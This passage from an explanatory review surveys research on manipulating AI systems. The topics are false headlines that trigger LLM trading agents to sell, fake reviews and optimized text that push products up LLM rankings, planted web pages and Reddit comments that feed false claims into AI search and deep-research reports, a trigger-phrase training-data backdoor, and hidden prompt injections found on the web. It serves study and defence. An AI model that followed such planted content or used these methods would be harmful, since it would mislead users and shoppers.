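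These results show that newer models don't automatically resist false news, though Luna's replies suggest that some have learned to wait. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. The models also had to answer using only the text they were given. Selling after a report of an accounting investigation can be reasonable when a model can't check the report, since it might be true.

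### Adding a market that responds

Wang and Saxena built a simulated market for a single stock to find out what happens when the agents' orders do affect prices. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, based on the selling rates the researchers had measured for the three models. Other traders bought when the price fell below the stock's true value of $100.

A false headline on its own lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents following DeepSeek's behaviour, it caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 agents this happened in 92% of runs, and with 300 in all of them. The agents all sold their whole positions within the same four minutes, faster than other traders could buy, so they didn't need to influence each other's opinions to cause the fall.

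The researchers then tried several controls on 400 agents. Without any, the deepest fall averaged 9.6%. Requiring a second source before an agent could act on the headline reduced this to 0.1%, but the simulation assumed that no second source would repeat the false story. A rule that froze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp price drop, without consulting the model, limited the fall to 1.1%. Stopping any agent that had lost 3% limited it to 3.6%.

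Loss limits that make agents sell, rather than just stop trading, are a common alternative, but they made things much worse in this simulation. When agents sold automatically after losing 3%, each wave of sales pushed more agents over the limit. Across the three kinds of market shock, 400 of 450 runs ended with the price down by more than half. None of the seven published trading-agent programs whose code the researchers examined enforced a loss limit outside the model.

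The exact number of agents needed for a crash means little outside the simulation, where the market was thin and every agent held the same stock. When the agents made decisions at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, 400 of them caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still did in 97%. Crashing a market five times as deep took about 1,500 agents. That is only 1% of Robinhood's reported agentic accounts, but their owners would all have to hold the same stock and use models that reacted the same way.

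### Have there been real attacks?

None of these studies documents a case of published false news causing a language-model agent to make a bad trade. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because the owner might see only an ordinary loss, or even a profit.

The closest incident that Na and colleagues cite is an alleged theft from AIXBT, a cryptocurrency trading agent, in March 2025. According to their source, an AI Incident Database entry, fraudulent prompts entered through the agent's dashboard led it to transfer 55.5 ether from its wallet, a six-figure loss in dollars. If that account is right, the attacker gave the agent commands through its own controls, which takes more access than posting a false story where the agent will read it.

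## Can a page's wording change what an AI search engine recommends?

A trading agent reads whatever its news feed delivers, but an AI search engine picks a handful of pages from a vast number. The wording of a seller's page can influence the answer only if the engine picks that page. Most experiments on GEO leave out this selection step. Researchers give a model a short list of pages or products, change the text of one, and check whether it moves up.

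### Where the wording can act

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined ten AI search products, including ChatGPT Search and Perplexity. At least eight rewrite the user's question into search queries before retrieving pages. Reranking follows retrieval, when a slower, more thorough model scores a shortlist of pages again before the LLM writes the answer. A page's wording can therefore affect retrieval, reranking and the LLM's written answer.

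Different qualities help a page at each stage of the search. Retrieval often begins with BM25, a formula that rewards pages containing the query's words and adjusts for length, so padding a page can lower its score. A reranker usually scores each passage separately on how well it answers the query. The LLM that writes the answer processes several candidates together, so a sentence comparing a product with its rivals can matter much more at that stage.

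An edit can therefore help at one stage and hurt at another. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite in which a model replaced "sleeping" with "somnolence". This might make a page sound more expert, but it makes the page a worse match for a search about sleeping.

### Four early experiments

Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimization" (GEO) in a 2023 preprint. They had a model rewrite web pages in particular styles, for example by adding statistics, quotations or citations, and measured how many words of the generated answer came from the page. According to Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, the rewriting raised a page's visibility by up to about 40%. The page was already in the model's input, so the result doesn't show whether an engine would have found it. It also doesn't show whether the answer would recommend a product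 on the page, since a page can supply more of an answer without its product being recommended.

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) studied an attacker who has a copy of the ranking model. The attacker's software uses the model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that raises a product's rank when the seller adds it to the description. Later tests of this method had mixed results. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that it did about as well as their own optimized strings, which moved the last-ranked of ten products to first place in roughly a third of cases in categories such as toys. When Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried it on 30 products in *GEO-BENCH*, it moved none of them to first place.

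Copies of commercial models are hard to get, but Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues did not need one for *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*. They added text to real consumer product websites and measured whether it changed the order in which a conversational search engine listed its sources. Their software proposes several texts, checks how the engine ranks each one, and refines the most successful. In the later test by Nimase and colleagues, a version of this method moved 24% of products to first place.

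Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr made test pages and checked whether two commercial services, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, would recommend them over competitors. Pages with injected instructions could bias the engines, but so could pages with only misleading claims. Their paper, *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), gives the example of a site that claims to sell the best and cheapest smartphones. An LLM is likely to recommend it to someone who asks for the best and cheapest smartphone, even if the claim is false. Ordinary SEO advice is also to use the phrases that customers search for, so it is hard to say where manipulation begins.

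### Does old search spam still work?

Chen and colleagues tested whether traditional search spam works on AI search engines. They ran 11,800 Google searches, looked for spam in the top 50 results, and chose 200 examples each of keyword stuffing, link farms, cloaking, redirection and pages that mix illicit promotions into copied legitimate text. They then ran the same queries three times on each of nine AI search engines.

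On average, the engines ran no search for 15.7% of the queries. When they searched, the retrieved results omitted the spam page 98.2% of the time. The LLM then did not cite 85.2% of the spam pages that were retrieved. For every 1,000 spam pages, that means about 843 searches, 15 retrieved pages and 2 citations, or a combined blocking rate of 99.78%.

Some of this protection was accidental. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the queries, mostly because it treated them as statements rather than search requests. The engines also rewrote queries, and when the researchers put the rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% no longer brought up the original spam page. With those queries, Google looked almost as resistant as the AI engines. The test also used only pages that had already succeeded on Google, so an engine with a different index would probably have done well against them anyway.

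The researchers then designed seven new methods for AI search engines. They built 450 test websites: 50 for each new method, 50 that used an old spam technique, and 50 plain ones. Each site promoted a different brand of the same type of product. They asked the engines for recommendations from these sites only. Two methods stood out. One broke the text into shorter paragraphs, and the other filled the page with queries that the engine was likely to write. On several engines, sites using these methods appeared at least twice as often as the plain ones.

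These results are less solid than those for old spam. The published figures are each method's share of all successes, so they don't show how often a method worked. The test sites were split into nine equal groups, so an even share would be about 11%. On Perplexity, sites with short paragraphs made up 37.5% of the test sites in the final answers, and plain sites made up none. But every share for Perplexity is a multiple of 12.5%, which is consistent with only eight appearances in total. On Storm, an open-source engine, plain sites had a larger share than those with short paragraphs (14% against 8%).

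*Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) summarises the study as showing that retrieval blocks most old spam while tactics aimed at LLMs still reach the stage where the model writes its answer. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, go further and cite it as evidence that manipulation aimed at the answer-writing model succeeds. The study only partly supports this. Its two most successful methods targeted query rewriting and retrieval. Two others targeted the answer-writing stage, and neither accounted for more than 15% of the appearances in any engine's answers.

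### A hose that moved from tenth place to first

The most dramatic results come from Jin and colleagues, who worked with product listings. They took 200 products in each of 15 categories, searched for each one on Amazon, and collected the top ten results. They then tried to get an LLM to recommend the last of the ten first. Software wrote an argument for that product, added it to the listing, and revised it based on the model's new ranking. Some of the arguments imitated a shopper's reasoning, and others imitated a customer review.

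With the more effective kind of text, the last product reached first place in 80.3% of cases and the top three in 86.6%, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

Yu and colleagues used the same method and published one of the texts in full. The query was "PCV valve hose", a car engine part. Amazon's search had already returned ten listings, with the target hose last. The experiment kept those ten fixed, so the attack could not change which listings were retrieved.

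The software added a review to the end of the hose's description. The supposed reviewer explains what they needed, describes testing several hoses, and says one named rival was not flexible enough and another failed under heat and pressure. GPT-4o-mini read all ten listings and put the hose first.

A language model had written the review, and nobody had tested any hoses. The text consists only of false claims arranged as a comparison, with no injected instruction. The other listings mostly described their own products, so the review was probably the only text in the search engine model's input that ranked one hose above another, and the model had no way to check it.

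In a complete search engine, listings with these texts would also have to get through retrieval and reranking. Their median length was 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest listings. The test engine that Kim and colleagues built cuts pages into overlapping passages of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). It would divide a 4,444-character listing into five or six passages and score each one separately. The passage that criticises the rivals might therefore never reach the LLM.

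The hose's result was unusually good. Yu and colleagues tested 1,152 texts on 480 Amazon searches and 96 web searches. The target ended up in the top three in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the added text. In 467 cases (41%), the target moved into the top three from outside it. Targets reached first place 56% of the time with fake reviews and 33% of the time with imitations of a shopper's reasoning.

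These rates are lower than the 80.3% that Jin and colleagues reported, perhaps because the model was different and the software could revise each text only five times. The baselines also differ. Jin and colleagues used Amazon's original order, which gives the last product a success rate of 0% by definition. Yu and colleagues had a model rank the unaltered Amazon listings, and the last product reached the top three in 7.1% of searches.

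Both studies helped the attacker considerably by letting the software revise each text against the model that would judge it, with the competing products already known. A real shopper might phrase the request differently and get a different set of competing products, which would make a review that criticises two particular hoses somewhat less effective.

When Yu and colleagues shortened the texts so that the listings were no longer than honest ones, the success rate fell from 51% to 17.5–19%. Single rewrites in the style of Aggarwal and colleagues put the product in the top three in only 7–9% of Amazon searches, about the same as no rewrite.

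### Comparing methods on the same lists

Differences in set-up make it hard to tell which methods are strongest. Nimase and colleagues therefore tested 15 of them on the same 729 products and pages, with the same ranking prompt. LLMs tend to favour certain positions in a list, so the researchers shuffled each list into ten different orders and used the target's median rank. Their benchmark, GEO-bench, is separate from an earlier set of test queries of the same name by Aggarwal and colleagues.

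They measured success as

gain = (rank before − rank after) / (L − 1)

where L is the number of items in the list. In a list of ten, a move from tenth place to first gives a gain of 9/9 = 1, and a move from sixth to fifth gives 1/9, or 0.11. The table shows results for the main ranking model, Llama-3.1-8B. The last column converts the average gain into places in a list of ten.

| Method | Average gain | Moved to first place | Places in a list of ten |
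|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trial and error against the ranker | 0.179 | 24% | 1.6 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 22% | 1.1 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 15% | 0.9 |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Persuasive text written in one attempt | 0.053 | 7% | 0.5 |
| Optimized strings (three methods) | 0.013–0.031 | 0–10% | 0.1–0.3 |

The strings did worst even though the software that produced them had full access to the ranking model. The software had optimized them for a different ranking prompt, and they worked poorly with the new one. Ordinary persuasive writing lost less of its effect when the prompt changed. The trial-and-error method had an advantage because it received the actual system's ranking of each attempt. Its lead over the combined rewrite was not statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons.

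The methods ranked in a similar order on all four LLMs, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between pairs of models. The size of the effect varied much more. The combined rewrite gained 0.279 on Mistral-7B but only 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini, where no method gained more than 0.1.

The researchers also tested a conventional reranker, which scores each item separately and writes no text. Its results agreed much less with those of the LLMs. Adding quotations raised an item's rank on every LLM but lowered it on the reranker (a gain of −0.103). If an engine uses a reranker to make a shortlist and an LLM to choose from it, quotations could keep a page off the shortlist even though they would have helped it with the LLM.

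The test also showed how much a result can depend on the evaluation. The researchers scored the texts from one published string method with both that method's own program and the shared one. The average gain was 0.25 with the method's own program but only 0.05 with the shared one. The two programs formatted the prompt and worded the request differently, and the shared one also shuffled the products. The researchers didn't test these differences one at a time, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Still, the size of the drop is a good reason not to compare headline figures from different papers.

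Most of the effective texts were recognisable, at least statistically. The researchers asked another LLM to score how likely each description was to contain material meant to influence a ranking system. Given one random trial-and-error text and one original description, it would score the manipulated one higher 95% of the time. But a working filter needs a cut-off, and honest sellers also praise their products. With the cut-off set to flag 6% of original descriptions, the filter caught 60% of the trial-and-error texts, but only 22% when a different model had written them. It caught 31% of the combined rewrites, while a simple list of promotional words caught 74%. The model that wrote the trial-and-error texts was instructed to avoid promotional words, but 44% of its texts contained at least one. None of the texts had been tuned to evade the LLM filter, so a seller who did this could probably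 get past it more often.

### Does an engine still find the edited page?

All of those tests started with a ready-made list. Kim and colleagues instead built a complete search engine over 171,003 web pages, with 2,700 test queries on subjects from medicine to shopping. It retrieves 100 passages with BM25, reranks them, and passes the top ten to GPT-5-mini, which writes an answer with citations.

For each query, the researchers picked one of the top ten pages at random. A language model rewrote the page without knowing the query, using one of ten methods from earlier GEO research. The researchers then returned the new version to the collection and reran the search. They also tested editing only the page's structural information, meaning its title, description, headings and machine-readable labels. The rows for body text, structural information and both show averages over the ten methods.

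| What the rewrite changed | In the top 20 at retrieval | In the top 10 after reranking | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Body text | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Structural information | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both | 67% | 75% | 48% |
| Both, with advice tailored to each stage | 75% | 80% | 58% |

Rewriting the body text made pages slightly less visible on average, the opposite of what generative engine optimization (GEO) is meant to do. The worst method, which greatly lengthened the pages, cut the citation rate from 50% to 39%. In shopping searches, every method reduced citations.

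Titles and descriptions helped retrieval because of how the engine combines its scores. It ranks each part of the page separately and adds up 1/(κ + rank) across the parts, where κ is a constant. With κ = 60, a common choice, if changing a few words moves a page's title from 40th to 5th place, the title's contribution rises by about half, from 1/100 to 1/65. The test engine gave every part equal weight, which commercial engines may not do.

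The fall at the reranking stage looks worse than it is because every target started in the top ten. Pages could only drop out, and even a harmless edit would have pushed some out. Rewrites that mainly polished the grammar lost 9% of their top-ten places. The retrieval figures could rise as well as fall, and they rose when the rewrite changed titles and descriptions. The drop in retrieval depended on the engine. With a retriever that matches meaning instead of exact words, rewriting the body text reduced the share of pages in the top 20 only from 68% to 66%.

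The table also helps explain why earlier tests found a benefit. Assuming only pages in the top ten can earn a citation, the engine cited 47 of every 84 rewritten pages that stayed there, or 56%, compared with 50% before rewriting. Part of that increase probably comes from weaker pages dropping out. A test of only the pages that stayed would show a benefit, even though the average page owner would have lost citations.

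### Do fixed lists exaggerate the effect?

A fixed list guarantees that the LLM will read the edited text, but no real engine guarantees this. It also leaves out any harm the edit does earlier in the process. Results from Kim and colleagues show that both problems are real.

But their test probably underestimates what a determined seller could do. The model that rewrote the pages didn't know the query, whereas a seller of engine hoses can guess what customers will ask. The rewrites also came from research on legitimate optimization, not from software that keeps trying new arguments until the ranking changes. When the researchers gave the model better advice for each stage, the citation rate rose from 50% to 58%. A fixed list is also fairly realistic for a shopping assistant on a single site, where the search often returns the same products and each seller controls one description.

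Tests on newer models haven't settled the question. Li and colleagues tested seven GEO methods on five models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their engine reranked ten pages and gave the model the best five. On average, about 50% of answers used the rewritten page as a source. This shows that recent models use such pages, but not how much the rewriting helped. Kim and colleagues' engine cited unedited pages from its top ten just as often.

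An experiment that gives the LLM a fixed list can overstate how often a product would come first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a search engine passes a certain hose to its LLM in 20% of relevant searches. When it does, the hose comes first 5% of the time with its original description and 50% of the time with a fake review added. The review therefore raises the hose's overall chance of coming first from 1% to 10%. A fixed-list experiment would correctly show a tenfold increase, but it would give a figure of 50% for the chance with the review, which is five times too high. If the longer listing also halved the hose's chance of being retrieved, its overall chance of coming first would be 5%, still five times the original 1%.

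The objection is therefore strongest against mild rewrites, which bring only small benefits. In the test by Kim and colleagues, rewriting the body text reduced the share of pages in the top 20 by 9% on average, and by 36% with the worst method. Losses of that size at retrieval would cancel a slight improvement in the final ranking, but not the gains that Yu and colleagues measured for fake reviews. None of these experiments tested a text tuned against the ranking model in a full search of many pages, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

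## Do false claims planted on the web reach AI answers?

A test on a live service includes the engine's own search of the web, which most of the ranking experiments leave out. Researchers have run such tests with harmless invented facts. The claims often reached the AI answers, most easily when nobody else had written about the subject.

### A spacecraft protocol that never existed

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, first examined which sites AI search engines cite. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten services, four mainly serving the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six mainly serving the Chinese-language web. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains, but a few sites supplied a large share. The 20 most-cited domains accounted for 70.8% of citations on Baidu's Wenxin and 20.5% on DeepSeek,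 which had the most even spread.

Many of the popular sites let strangers post. The researchers tried to open accounts on 22 publishing sites linked to frequently cited domains, and found it fairly easy to register and post on 15 of them. Most sites showed new posts within minutes.

The team then made up the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%, and published an article about it on each of nine sites. They did the same for an imaginary ergonomic keyboard, and for a made-up statistic about AI replacing junior programmers, a subject many people had already written about. For a week, they asked every service five questions a day on each subject. Because the names and figures were invented, the researchers could tell when an answer had drawn on their articles.

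| Planted subject | Services that cited an article (of 10) | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 | 36% | 5% |
| Made-up statistic in a real debate | 3 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages include each service only from the day it first cited the subject, and they exclude services that never did. Across all ten services and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a marker.

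A citation doesn't mean the engine presented the claim as true. After first citing the protocol, Perplexity cited it in 37% of answers but never repeated any of the markers. Even a repeated marker is ambiguous, because an answer that quoted the 94.7% figure to question it would still count as repeating it.

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, says that the other topics mostly didn't make it into AI answers. That is a fair summary of the table, but planted claims did better in the study's second test. The researchers invented ten more things, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television show, and posted about each on the three sites that had worked best. Nine of the ten reached at least one service within a week. The one failure was a scented storage box, apparently because the engines misread its name. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4%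 cited a post and 28.8% repeated a marker, though DeepSeek cited none of the ten.

The choice of site mattered a lot. In another test, the researchers wrote pairs of articles about obscure travel destinations, posting one on a site that AI search engines often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always surfaced first. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts before any engine picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citations in a week. TrustRank put link farms at a similar disadvantage.

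Extra posts seemed to bring more citations on a site the engines already favoured. An invention with one article on the Chinese portal Sohu received 24 citations, and one with 20 articles received 128. However, each article count was tested with a different invention, so the subjects may explain part of the difference.

Deleting the articles didn't immediately remove them from the answers. The researchers took down the original 27 on day 11, and Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, was still citing the protocol on day 15.

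### Why subjects with little coverage are easiest

A data void is a subject on which the web has little or no reliable content. A search engine can only rank pages that exist, so if only one page matches the query, it comes first however bad it is. A language model answering from those results then has nothing in its input that contradicts the page, and it probably learned nothing about the subject in training. A person looking at a list of search results might notice that they were few and strange, but a fluent answer with a citation hides this.

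For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues created 56 subjects of this kind and published one page about each. One page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red, and another defined "algorithmic sanctuary zones", a term the researchers had coined. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every subject in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. Of the 504 answers, 31% used, cited or listed the planted page, and nearly all of those cited it.

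| Where the page was | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site over six years old, which Google indexed automatically | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site, with pages submitted to Google by hand | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site, left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So for a false claim to reach AI answers, it isn't enough that no other pages cover the subject. The search engine must also have found the page. The study's conditions combine a site's age, its reputation and how it was indexed, so the study can't show which of the three mattered most.

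Page style had no detectable effect. Most pages included features that are supposed to attract citations, such as statistics and an early summary, but the ten pages without them did about as well. Ten pages are too few to rule out a modest benefit from these features.

Claims attached to a recent event succeeded most often, and conspiracy theories least often. The researchers suggest that loaded questions may make the models more cautious, but they didn't test this.

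Asking sceptically did little to keep the planted page out of answers. The page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference well within chance. But answers that cited or used the page expressed some doubt more often after a sceptical question (41%) than after a neutral one (16%).

Every question mentioned the planted idea, which makes the attack look easier than it would often be. A parent who asks which supplements are safe for children won't come across a page about a supplement nobody has heard of. The attacker first has to get people to ask about the supplement by name, for example by praising it in a parents' forum and telling others to look it up. Guerra and colleagues assume this step has already worked.

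They also didn't plant anything in well-covered subjects for comparison, so their study doesn't measure how much easier a data void makes the attack. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a data void helps, since the invented protocol did much better than the statistic in a crowded debate, but the two subjects differed in other ways. The keyboard was also new to the web, but only three services cited it, probably because questions about buying a keyboard bring up pages about real ones too. If so, whether there is a data void depends on the question as well as the subject.

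### Adding a comment to a page that agents already read

A false claim about a popular subject could avoid competing with other pages by appearing on one that the engine already uses. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents run many searches and write a long report with sources.

They asked five such systems 176 questions on 11 topics, including brunch and cancelling a Comcast subscription. In the three open-source systems, 17–23% of the retrieved pages came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, where ordinary users post the content. Reddit alone supplied more than half of these pages. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from such sites, while OpenAI's Deep Research took only three of its 748 citations from them.

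The same pages kept coming up for different questions. For example, 19 of Gemini's citations were to one YouTube video about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service. An attacker therefore doesn't have to guess what a user will ask or the agent will search for. A comment on the right page could reach many people who ask about the same topic.

Posting comments could have misled real people, so the researchers instead used software that intercepted the search results on their own computers and added about 13 words to the short extract from one page. For the topic of Mexican food in Austin, the added words recommended Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist. The agent's report then described it as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page.

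| System | Altered page retrieved | Report named the invented product or business | Report named it, when the page was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

In the study, poisoning one page got the attacker's content into 22–37% of reports across all runs. The 38–51% range in the abstract covers only runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page, as the table shows.

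The researchers obtained even these lower rates by simulating a well-informed attacker. For each system and topic, they altered the user-written page that the system had retrieved most often in earlier runs on the same questions. A real attacker would have to estimate which page that was from ordinary searches. The comment would also have to survive moderation and appear in the search engine's extract. When the agents instead received whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end, they named the invention in 30–53% of the runs that retrieved an altered thread.

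False claims got into reports more often on some subjects than others. When the agents saw the altered page, they named an invented roadside assistance company in 45–100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. In a separate test of 460 questions about dietary supplements and similar substances, Co-STORM retrieved the altered content 99 times and named a nonexistent compound in 46 reports (10%).

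All three systems ran on the ageing GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers couldn't alter what the commercial agents retrieved. The live tests by Liu and colleagues partly fill this gap by showing that current commercial services do pick up strangers' posts. Some evidence also suggests that people are trying this on Reddit. After an early draft of the study appeared, the moderators of a forum about medical supplements said they were already dealing with such attempts, and they changed how they moderated.

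### The trade in AI answers

On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV devoted part of its annual consumer-rights programme to companies that sell places in AI answers, a service they call generative engine optimization (GEO). Its main example was the Apollo-9, a smart wristband with "quantum-entanglement sensors". According to China Media Project (2026), an industry insider invented the product at CCTV's request, using the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program that was openly on sale.

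In the test described in City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI*, the program wrote promotional articles and published two through accounts prepared in advance. Two hours later, an AI model asked about the Apollo-9 repeated their claims. Over the next three days, the insider published 11 more articles, including fake expert reviews and industry rankings. He then asked for recommendations of smart health bracelets without naming the product, and two models listed the Apollo-9 near the top.

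The last result is the most worrying, because the chatbots could have recommended plenty of real products in answer to a general question about wristbands. But it was a television demonstration of one product. TechRepublic's *China Probe* points out that the programme didn't name the two chatbots, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test on them. China Daily gives a faster timeline, in which both models recommended the wristband within hours of the articles going up.

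After the broadcast, DoNews' *直击315* (2026) reported that several chatbots now identified the product as fake, Qwen refused to answer a question about it, and DeepSeek still treated it as real. By then, chatbots could find news reports about the hoax, so the Apollo-9 was no longer a data void, and the improved answers may not mean that the chatbots had become better at screening out false claims.

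The trade continued. In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that the broadcast had made the service better known and that sellers had become more careful in describing it. They used to promise to make models recommend a product, but now offered "source management" or more accurate recognition of a brand.

A typical job starts with a list of AI services and the questions customers might ask them. The seller writes articles to match and places them on paid news sites, which models tend to treat as reliable, or on cheaper accounts at large portals. The seller asks the chatbot about the product before and after the campaign, and considers the job done if the brand now appears in the answer. This is a weak test because answers vary from day to day.

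The buyers are often smaller or newer brands that can't afford major advertising campaigns. Makers of health devices and cosmetics are especially keen because their margins are high and industry standards are loose. In one case, articles on minor websites claimed that a little-known liquor had ranked above the famous brands Moutai and Wuliangye overall, and several AI services then listed it among China's ten best.

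Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 GEO providers, whose advertised entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. They then paid another provider $14 to promote an imaginary medical imaging technique. Within 28 minutes of payment, the provider had put up 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. Because this was a single purchase and the subject had no competition, it shows that the service can work but not how often it does.

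Some publishers flood the web with machine-written pages to earn advertising money. In *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, Flynn and Fischer (2026) report data from DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising. Monthly requests for adverts from low-quality AI-made pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. In the second quarter, there were more than five times as many such sites as a year earlier, and their traffic had quadrupled.

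A page sends an advert request when it has space to fill, so these figures measure how much advertising the sites could carry. They don't measure how often AI search engines cite the pages or whether the pages contain false claims. Better detection by DoubleVerify could account for part of the increase.

### Does the Pravda network flood chatbots or fill gaps?

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Researchers disagree about how much the network influences chatbots and why.

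NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim once neutrally, once with a leading question, and once in the role of someone who wanted to spread it. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, and 56 linked to the network's articles. NewsGuard concluded that the network was "infecting" chatbots by publishing in enormous volume.

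Alyukov and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They collected 416 answers from four chatbots to questions about claims ranging from widely discussed to very obscure. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% mentioned the network's sites, often to debunk them. The mentions were concentrated in answers to questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary, Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids rather than a flood of disinformation.

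The two rates mostly measure different things. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and a third of its prompts were requests for help spreading them. This is a good way to find failures but a poor guide to what ordinary users see. The Harvard study was small and covered fewer chatbots, so its 5% isn't a reliable estimate for ordinary use either.

The experiments with planted pages support the explanation based on gaps, since they show that a single page can be enough to get a false claim into an AI answer when nothing competes with it. But publishers can also fill gaps deliberately. A network that publishes millions of articles will cover many obscure claims that no newspaper has checked, and each of those articles may be the best match for somebody's question, whether or not the publisher planned it.

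### Text that models absorb in training

All the effects the field tests measured came through retrieval. A chatbot that repeats a claim two hours after it was published must have found it through a search, because companies take months to train a new model. In Beijing Youth Daily, Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology warns against treating retrieved false claims as the same problem as false text in a model's training data.

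If an engine retrieves a false page, its operator can block the page and the next answer will improve. Deleting the page has no effect on a model that has already trained on it, because the text has already changed the model's parameters. But an attacker who targets training has to wait much longer for a result and can't be sure that the developer will include the page.

Souly and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents such an attack needs, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. To make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, they added documents to the training data that contained the phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 documents were enough for every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much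 clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably.

Many researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, larger models become easier to poison in relative terms, because their larger training sets give an attacker more places to hide the same 250 documents.

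The result doesn't show that 250 articles could make a model repeat a false claim. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so no other text counteracted the planted articles. A false claim about a war or a well-known company would have to compete with all the other training data on the subject. An invented product is closer to the trigger phrase because less other text would contradict it, but the experiment tested only whether a model would produce gibberish, not whether it would recommend a wristband. The largest model tested was also much smaller than today's leading ones.

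Lian describes a possible cycle in which companies publish AI-written promotional text, chatbots retrieve and repeat it, and developers train later models on the results. A claim that started with one seller would then seem to have many independent sources. Neither the field tests nor the experiment by Souly and colleagues followed a planted claim through this whole cycle.

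## How common are hidden instructions to AI readers, and do they work?

An injected instruction succeeds if a model follows it, unlike a planted false claim, which the model only has to treat as true. Researchers have found thousands of injected instructions on the public web. Models rarely followed them in the largest test, but one carefully designed instruction worked on most leading models more than 80% of the time.

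### Why a model can take page text for a command

An LLM receives its instructions and the text of a web page as one stretch of text. It has learned to act on requests written in ordinary language, so it may act on one it finds in the page. Developers can mark where the page begins and train the model to treat everything after that point as material to summarise, but the model has learned this distinction only from examples and sometimes gets it wrong.

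Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first full account of the problem in 2023. *ResumeShield* (2026) credits them with showing that applications which mix retrieved content with instructions can be attacked remotely. The attacker needs only a page that the model will read, not access to the user's account or the AI company's systems.

### Searching the web for instructions

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions and reviewed the matches, partly in groups. About half of the matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The team confirmed 15,387 instances of injected instructions on 11,722 pages.

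The study's abstract attributes all of these to 1.2 billion web addresses, but only 12,075 instances, on 9,676 pages, came from the archive. The rest came from Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet servers, where the researchers had searched for suspicious phrases. Only the archive figure can be used to estimate prevalence, which works out at about one page in 124,000.

About 70% of the instances were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in a page's code or the technical headers that a server sends with it. Text hidden by styling brought the share to 87%. In the archive, site operators had placed four-fifths of the instructions, and less than 2% were in visitors' comments or posts.

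Google also searched Common Crawl for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. It found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl's contents also change from month to month, which could account for some of the increase.

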